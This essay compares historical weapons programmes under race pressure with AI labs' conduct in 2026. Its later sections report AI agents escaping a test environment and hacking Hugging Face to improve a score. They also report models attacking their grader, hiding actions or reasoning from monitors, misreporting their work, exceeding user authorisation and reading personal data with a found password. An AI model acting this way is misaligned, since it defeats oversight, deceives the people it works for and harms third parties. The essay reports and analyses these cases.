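In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met at Berkeley under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth and might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse. If this reaction sustained itself, a single test would burn the whole atmosphere.

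Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Critch predicted the opposite attitude. In the waiting calculation, Compton's belief that humanity would survive if his side lost (a high *b*) is a reason to wait. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer continued the programme because they feared a German bomb, and tried to work out the risk in the meantime. This was sensible, because they were still years away from a test.

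In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls in an interview with Horgan that he looked into the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. At Los Alamos, Teller passed the question to Emil Konopinski, who made more thorough calculations.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the energy from fusing nitrogen with the energy that hot air radiates away. For unknown quantities, they chose values that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air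 to that temperature. A fireball of the necessary size would also lose extra energy through collisions between light and electrons (Compton scattering).

They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when scientists were extrapolating further from what they knew. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out ignition of the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances.

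A probability has nevertheless become part of the story. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. He infers that Compton probably did give it to Buck, since Compton never corrected her. Bethe said at one time that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and at another that Compton had made the number up.

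If Compton did accept odds of three in a million, he accepted about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, not counting future generations. The war killed more people than that on an average day, so one could defend the decision. But a handful of scientists should not have made it alone. Daniel Ellsberg wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that he knew of no evidence that the scientists ever raised the matter with the country's civilian leaders.

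Ord credits the team for checking but criticises the conditions in which it did so. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people judging whether the bomb was safe to build were people who wanted it. He cites Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, to show that such people could make large mistakes. The bomb's designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the bomb, would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted.

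The comparison is a little unfair, because the ignition calculation used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and the Castle Bravo calculation did not. But pessimistic assumptions about known reactions give no protection against a reaction that everybody has overlooked. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the ignition argument had a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument left a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk would then have been ten in a million, about three times the limit in Buck's article.

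In early 1946, after the war, an outsider did object. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote a letter worrying that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but thought outsiders would find the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe very weak. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

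### The deadline for Trinity

By 1945 the project had a new deadline. President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and his government wanted him to know beforehand whether he had a working bomb. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how the competing demands of international politics, secrecy and safety determined the date of the first test, Trinity.

The scientists tested the plutonium bomb despite the deadline. They were willing to use the uranium bomb in combat without a full-scale trial, because its design was simple and they had tested every component. But the plutonium bomb was far more complicated, and most of them refused to use it untried. A dud over enemy territory would have lost the surprise and given the enemy a large amount of plutonium, so even the people in the greatest hurry wanted the test.

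Precautions for nearby residents had weaker support. In a rehearsal in May 1945, the team blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with radioactive liquid to study how fallout would spread. The explosion threw about 98% of the radioactive material into the sky, much more than expected. About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the project's land would receive a measurable dose. The army still prepared 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles for an evacuation, along with a press release that would blame exploding gas shells. Residents could not object to the test or leave beforehand, because nobody told them about it.

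Rain was a particular danger because it could concentrate fallout on a small area. The project's meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had preferred other dates, but the test was set for 16 July because of the Potsdam conference. When a thunderstorm arrived that night, Groves and Oppenheimer waited about an hour and a half for it to clear and then went ahead. Fallout drifted over ranches to the north-east, where it burned cattle and exposed people whom Oppenheimer had expected to be safe, and the soldiers evacuated nobody.

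The preparation of the bomb was also rushed. There were too few sound blocks of explosive for both Trinity and a trial implosion without plutonium. George Kistiakowsky, the head of the explosives division, therefore spent most of a night drilling into faulty blocks and filling their air pockets with molten explosive. He did it himself because he didn't want to ask anyone else to. Two days before Trinity, the first results from the trial implosion suggested that the bomb would fail. Bethe then worked out that the measurements could not have distinguished a good implosion from a bad one, and Trinity went ahead.

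### Carrying on without a German rival

By about the beginning of December 1944, Groves was convinced that Germany had no serious bomb programme, so the original reason for hurrying had gone. The Federation of American Scientists claims that British scientists knew this by the summer of 1943 but made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat explains why he left Los Alamos in December 1944. He was a Polish physicist on the British team and had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In March he had been shocked to hear Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go home.

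Rotblat's colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. None of these motives requires a German competitor, so a project that begins out of fear of a rival can easily continue after the rival is gone.

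Ord notes that the planners wanted the bombs ready before the war ended by other means. With Germany out of the race, that meant hurrying to finish before Japan surrendered. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition asking the government to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bombs, but it failed to change the decision to use them.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the work, and hardly anybody knew the reason for it. Security officers had compiled a dossier portraying him as a Soviet spy. They conceded it was worthless after he exposed fabrications in it, but still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. The agreed cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. According to CERN Courier, few others at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue.

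Rotblat's motives for leaving the project may have been more mixed than the usual story suggests. In a blog post, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and a diplomatic quarrel over French scientists gave the head of the British team a reason to remove anyone who was not British. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, commented on the post that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after Groves's remark about the Soviets. The end of the German programme therefore explains when he left better than the remark does.

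### The American lead, 1945–1954

After the war the United States came closer to the position Critch described than any other country has. It expected to lose its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union ended that monopoly with a test in August 1949. In June 1950 the United States still led, with nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied how American officials reacted as this lead shrank. He concluded that they discussed preventive war much more seriously than people later remembered.

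Some advocates of preventive war were outside the government. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The government promptly disavowed the speech. Days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites in a week if ordered to, and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. The air force suspended him.

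Preventive war probably had more supporters than these outbursts suggest. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal. Support is therefore hard to measure, because historians have to judge which hints to count as advocacy.

The idea also reached the top of government. Between February and April 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. The chapter “NSC-68” in *America’s Cold Warrior* describes this as "no time for prolonged reflection", and Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. His team considered preventive war and rejected it, though it wanted American forces to strike first if they could see a Soviet attack coming. (This left room for the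 reciprocal fear that Schelling described.)

President Eisenhower returned to the question in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. He wrote to his Secretary of State that if the contest went on indefinitely, its cost might drive the country into war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, they would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet thermonuclear arsenal became too dangerous. Eisenhower's official policy at the end of that year ruled out preventive war.

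### Why no attack came

Doubt about winning is the reason for American restraint with the strongest support in the documents, at least for the first half of the period. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and military planners built this assumption into their emergency war plan. Nitze's team agreed, and added that Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. Trachtenberg argues that officials wanted to avoid a showdown while they felt weak, and became more willing to risk one as American rearmament took effect. If he is right, part of this restraint existed because the United States was not ready, and it would not have lasted.

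The destruction that victory would bring seems to have mattered more as the weapons improved. In June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

Moral objections are harder to weigh, because a politician has every reason to claim them. Truman told the public in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. But similar objections appear in secret papers, where officials had less to gain by raising them. Nitze's team wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, condemned the 1954 proposal as contrary to the nation's founding principles. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a norm against preventive war restrained both Truman and Eisenhower.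 Gentile's observation fits his argument, since officials would have had no reason to speak in code if the norm had been weak.

The evidence that alliances helped restrain the United States from preventive war is more indirect. Many American bombers needed bases in Britain and other countries, and Western Europe would have suffered the Soviet response. When Truman seemed to suggest in late 1950 that he might use atomic bombs in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington to object. His visit shows that an ally pressed the United States over the use of the bomb, though not over preventive war in particular.

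Civilian control explains why no general started a war on his own. Truman kept the bombs in the custody of a civilian agency, and the air force removed Anderson just for talking about preventive war. But civilian control cannot explain why the presidents themselves held back. The most striking discussion of preventive war in the documents came from Eisenhower, who held that control as president.

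The pressure to hurry did affect what the United States built. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue, after a meeting of only a few minutes in which he asked whether the Russians could build one too. A country that expects to lose its advantage can try to renew it instead of attacking while it is still ahead. This is less dangerous, but it also gives the rival a reason to speed up.

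Nine years without an attack is good evidence that a leader in this position is not bound to strike, but weaker evidence that the danger was small. Even with a 10% chance each year that a president would choose war, there would have been a 39% chance of no attack in nine years (0.9⁹).

### The plutonium works at Mayak

The leaders of the Soviet programme wanted to end the American nuclear monopoly as quickly as possible, but they were short of uranium. Ord reports that uranium captured in Germany let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. The reactor began operating in June 1948 at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals.

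Within months of the Soviet reactor's start-up, the tubes that held its fuel were corroding and leaking. Participants later recalled that in January 1949 its managers could either discard the damaged fuel and wait for uranium they did not have, or have workers pull out tens of thousands of intensely radioactive pieces, sort them and put the good ones back. They chose to save the fuel, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the programme, joined in the sorting. The reactor was running again by the spring, and the first Soviet bomb exploded that August.

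The details of that decision come largely from memoirs, but the evidence for high radiation doses is much better. Researchers measure doses in grays or sieverts, which are equivalent for the gamma rays that made up most of the external dose. International guidelines now limit workers to an average of 0.02 sieverts a year. At Mayak, average external doses were around 0.2 grays a year or more until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* gives an average of 0.3 sieverts for 1951, fifteen times the modern limit, and finds that 17% of the workers it covers received more than 1 sievert in total.

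A few people accumulated as much as 10 grays over a long period, a dose that would almost certainly kill someone who received it all at once. The 22,377 workers in *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* received an average total of 0.43 grays. By a common rule of thumb, each sievert adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of fatal cancer, so the average worker's risk rose by about 2 points. The researchers excluded 43 people from their analysis for having had acute radiation sickness.

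Workers also breathed in plutonium dust, most heavily between 1949 and 1958, when they had no respirators. According to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers*, the plant did not begin to monitor this internal exposure until the 1960s.

The race alone does not explain the exposures at Mayak. Hanford, the plant that made the plutonium for Trinity, also worked to a wartime deadline, but its workers received far lower doses over the years. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the Mayak exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. That may well explain much of the exposure to plutonium dust, but it does not explain the gamma doses well, because workers wore film badges from the start and managers could have seen the doses adding up.

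Hanford had more money and uranium than Mayak. Mayak's workers also had nobody independent to complain to. They lived in a closed city a few kilometres from the plant, and the programme answered to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief. Villagers downstream had even less say when, from 1949, the plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa, the river that supplied their drinking water.

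The emergency continued after the successful test of August 1949. Average radiation doses were still very high in 1951, and *Risk of stomach cancer incidence in a cohort of Mayak PA workers* describes 1948 to 1958 as the period with the worst working conditions. The Soviet Union still had far fewer bombs than the United States, so its managers could always give a reason to hurry.

### How far the comparison reaches

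All three programmes are famous partly because they were in a hurry, so they are not a random sample. A fair test would also include programmes that were under the same pressure and kept up their precautions. The comparison with Hanford shows how much such a case can change the explanation.

States also differ from companies. Truman and Eisenhower answered to voters and allies, and no court could have closed the Manhattan Project. A company has to obey a government, at least while the government is stronger, and its staff can usually resign. But a company's leaders may have far less experience than a president in deciding whether to use force, and far fewer people whose job is to argue with them.

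The largest difference is the technology. Physicists could put an upper limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere because they knew which reactions to check and could choose pessimistic values for every uncertain number. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for a misaligned AGI. A second plutonium bomb of the same design would also behave much like the one tested, whereas a misaligned AGI might behave well during a test because it recognised the test.

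## How have AI labs behaved when they feared losing their lead?

Nobody has reported an AI lab attempting a pivotal act, so the labs' record can only contain milder examples of haste, such as cutting a test short to meet a launch date. Labs have also shown some restraint, as in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work without assurance that competitors would do the same.

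### Does any lab have the lead Critch imagined?

The team in Critch's prediction is ahead of everyone else and already has a technology it could use against them, but real leads seem short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the American AI companies. He added that Chinese models rarely trail American ones by more than six to twelve months. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a large concession, and short leads make it look larger, so he had some reason to understate the gaps.

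The lead also changes quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged that Anthropic's products had struggled against OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic then had the best public model again with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released that model less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This is one commentator's opinion, and he expected the new lead to be safe only until OpenAI's next release.

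Products are a poor guide to what a lab has in private, however. Five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, according to the sources of Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, another Axios article. A lab can only guess at its rivals' private models, so it could believe it was well ahead when it was level. (In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know less about one another take more care, which is some comfort.)

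At least one lab also has part of the technology the plan would need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its safety framework, the published rules that set which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Hacking competitors was Critch's first example of a forcible shutdown. But nothing suggests that OpenAI could keep every competitor shut down afterwards, and a competitor a few months behind would soon have a similar tool to defend itself.

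In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company that runs a site where developers share models. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

### The fear of a rival's "AGI dictatorship"

The fear that someone else will get AGI first predates all of these systems. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI later that year. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

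The same lawsuit made public emails from September 2017, when the founders were discussing a new for-profit structure and Musk wanted control of it. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They said it would be a bad idea, for the same reason, to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

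In the race model, people who describe a rival's success as a dictatorship have high enmity, the attitude that makes leaders cut precautions. But Sutskever and Brockman used the fear of dictatorship to argue for limits on their own side. This supports Bostrom's view that distrust within a group can restrain it. The emails don't propose attacking DeepMind or skipping tests, and in 2017 OpenAI had nothing it could have used in either way.

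### Shortened tests

The clearest reports of labs cutting back on safety testing date from 2024 and 2025. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. It had invited staff to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

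In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days to evaluate new models, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made the process more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can run much faster than manual ones, so this may be true. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Tests lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

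These reports support Critch's claim that a team under pressure checks less. They rely mostly on anonymous sources, and the deadlines were for ordinary products. Neither report concerns a team that planned to use its AI against anyone, and neither model is known to have been capable of irreversible damage.

Evidence that labs feel pressure is easier to find than evidence that pressure leads them to take risks. In December 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. That shows alarm about a competitor but not riskier behaviour, because a company can respond by moving staff between projects and still run every test.

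The same newsletter criticised DeepSeek, a Chinese lab slightly behind the leading American ones, for releasing its v3.2 model without mentioning safety tests in the accompanying documents. DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the piece, thought the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but he worried that the apparent neglect would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too. A company could argue that it has little reason to hold back its own dangerous models if others will exist anyway.

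### Present arguments that time is short

OpenAI argues for hurrying on grounds of defence. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, describes a "defenders window" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The phrase, which he takes from Brockman, refers to the limited period in which the best AI can help defenders repair critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread.

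Here the lab uses its head start to repair widely used software rather than to disable rivals. The repairs also help competitors, so they have no reason to stop the work. The lab doesn't need to surprise anyone either, because it has to tell the software's maintainers what is wrong. The head start ends when others get similar AI, whether or not anyone threatens the lab.

The argument can still push a lab to shorten testing. If attackers will have an equally capable model in six months, a lab that cuts testing from two months to two weeks gives defenders about five and a half months to make repairs instead of four. But if the rushed lab's safeguards fail, attackers can use its model at once and defenders get no head start. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by releasing Astra generally while limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders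 to follow.

Lehane also says that governments are running out of time to legislate lasting safeguards, and that the greater risk now is waiting too long. He wants governments and labs to agree on when AI development should slow or stop, and says OpenAI will slow its own work when it cannot make a system safe enough.

Arguments about China are closer to the reasoning Critch feared. In September 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters". In the waiting calculation, this amounts to setting humanity's prospects after losing the race (*b*) close to zero. In the example where a month of testing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, a team that believed this could justify acting at once if it had just a 6% chance of being stopped during that month.

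Amodei partly shares the concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top", and he denies that the company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. A race to the top requires no attack on anyone, but he admits that it works better for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. So a lab with no hostile plan can still have a principled reason to protect its lead, and it can cite that reason whenever somebody proposes a delay.

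### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might reach the Critical cyber level. OpenAI describes both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its best models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its projects one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) of the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

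OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It does say that ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued throughout, as did some other research and work on products for customers. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be at the Critical level.

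Outsiders could confirm only a little of this. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it would delay Astra's release, but the official did not claim to have checked what was running on OpenAI's computers. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

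A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company also halted other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. Work resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

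OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during the pause. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates the launches to the week before 29 September. The company had presumably finished training both models, so the launches do not contradict its account. But they mean that OpenAI lost research time to the pause without having to delay products that were ready to sell.

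OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI is the only source for most of this, but one result has some outside support. The exercise exposed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers have since published a record of the flaw.

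Both pauses followed an incident in which a model got out of its test environment. They show that OpenAI was willing to give up a few weeks of training after a failure, even with competitors close behind. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have stopped because of a warning alone, though it delayed Astra partly for that reason.

### Did haste cause the Hugging Face break-in?

The companies' accounts do not establish that the race was to blame for the break-in. OpenAI did not name schedule pressure as a cause in its August and September statements. Amodei does not name it either in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), although he argues there that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous in general. Drawing on METR's investigation, he describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried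 to hack the system that graded them.

OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use of its best models and their main training runs. It had not monitored all the other runs in which models could use tools. It also had not applied the safeguards it was already using for its customers to the test that went wrong. It later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

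We can only infer why the lab had not monitored more widely before July. Haste is a plausible reason, since monitoring takes computing power that a company in a hurry would rather use for research. But the lab may also have honestly misjudged which work was dangerous. To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had proposed wider monitoring before July and what answer they received.

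Anthropic had similar failures during cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner. Its models accessed real computer systems because the test environment had been mistakenly left connected to the internet, against instructions. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, and read an individual's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports these details from documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic responded by suspending some of its cyber tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The documented cause is a configuration error, which is more common when people are rushed but also happens when they are not.

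### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

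The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing complicated tasks. Jain said that a model that keeps going past obstacles is more useful but also more likely to use tools or services without permission. OpenAI therefore gave up a model whose greater capability its customers would have noticed.

After cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the model's deceptive behaviour, train it away with further reinforcement learning, and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. OpenAI lost one product launch at a time when it was releasing new models every few weeks.

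OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the public knows of the results mainly from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. No outside evaluator has confirmed them. However, a company has little apparent reason to invent deceptive behaviour in its own product, so the finding is more believable than a favourable one would be. The decision also made commercial sense, because OpenAI would soon lose customers if its assistant used services without permission and then misreported it.

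This is fairly strong evidence that labs under pressure don't always release what they have. It is weaker evidence about Critch's team, because the faults appeared in tests and the company had something else it could release, which a team with a single chance to act would not.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice of a lead may have been holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 because it could find and exploit security flaws. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is otherwise very critical of the company, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this.

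On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model gains its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

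Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, so the decision was less sudden than the headlines suggested. It said then that the delay was to protect against theft, and the November essay added alignment as a second reason. Nothing at Anthropic had prompted the delay, but Amodei had cited the Hugging Face break-in in September as one of two reasons for the whole industry to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

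How much a six-week delay would set Anthropic back depends on how fast it would otherwise have moved. If its lead over the nearest American company were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. METR's researchers had worked inside Anthropic from August to October. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six weeks of progress would equal about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace, with a range of 8 to 18.

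That overstates the loss, because much of the work went on. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company had also launched two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. On the other side, it postponed the general release of some more advanced models and limited the internal use of another while testing continued, as IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports. (It is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses new models to develop stronger ones.)

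Anthropic's use of the time is some evidence that the delay was more than a gesture. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though the count is weak evidence of how serious they were. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives both figures, which come from Amodei's essay.

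Tech Trenches correctly objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day on which pretraining starts. The company alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and METR's published estimate of Anthropic's pace does not fill the gap. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a document for investors carries legal risk. That inference is sensible, but the legal risk does not show how long the company would have needed anyway to prepare for such a large training run.

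Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. A promise to stop would mean more if the company said in advance which test results would make it stop.

### What staff told Axios

On 24 November, six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She based this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of them thought the problem could be solved, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

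The sources gave technical reasons. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable but also better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting round safety measures. Researchers have relied on monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitor.

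Employees who understood these risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives no longer grasped how serious the danger was. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson gave the delay to pretraining as an example.

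The two companies employ thousands of people, so "many" could mean a small minority, even though two dozen sources are a lot for one article. Worried staff may also be the most likely to talk to a reporter. Some people have said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development.

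Staff at these companies can object, and their views reach executives and newspapers. Restraining a team that holds a powerful technology is a different matter, and Critch predicted that colleagues would find it hard. Nobody has reported a case in which staff objections alone stopped a launch or a training run. Management decided on the pauses of 2026, though staff warnings may have contributed in ways that outsiders cannot see.

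According to the article, some people inside and outside the companies want to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. This would bring the labs closer to the position Critch described. It would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also leave a small group holding a technology that the public and competitors could not examine. Competitors who knew that such models existed but not what they could do might well fear them more than a product they could buy and test.

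### Commercial reasons to hurry and to wait

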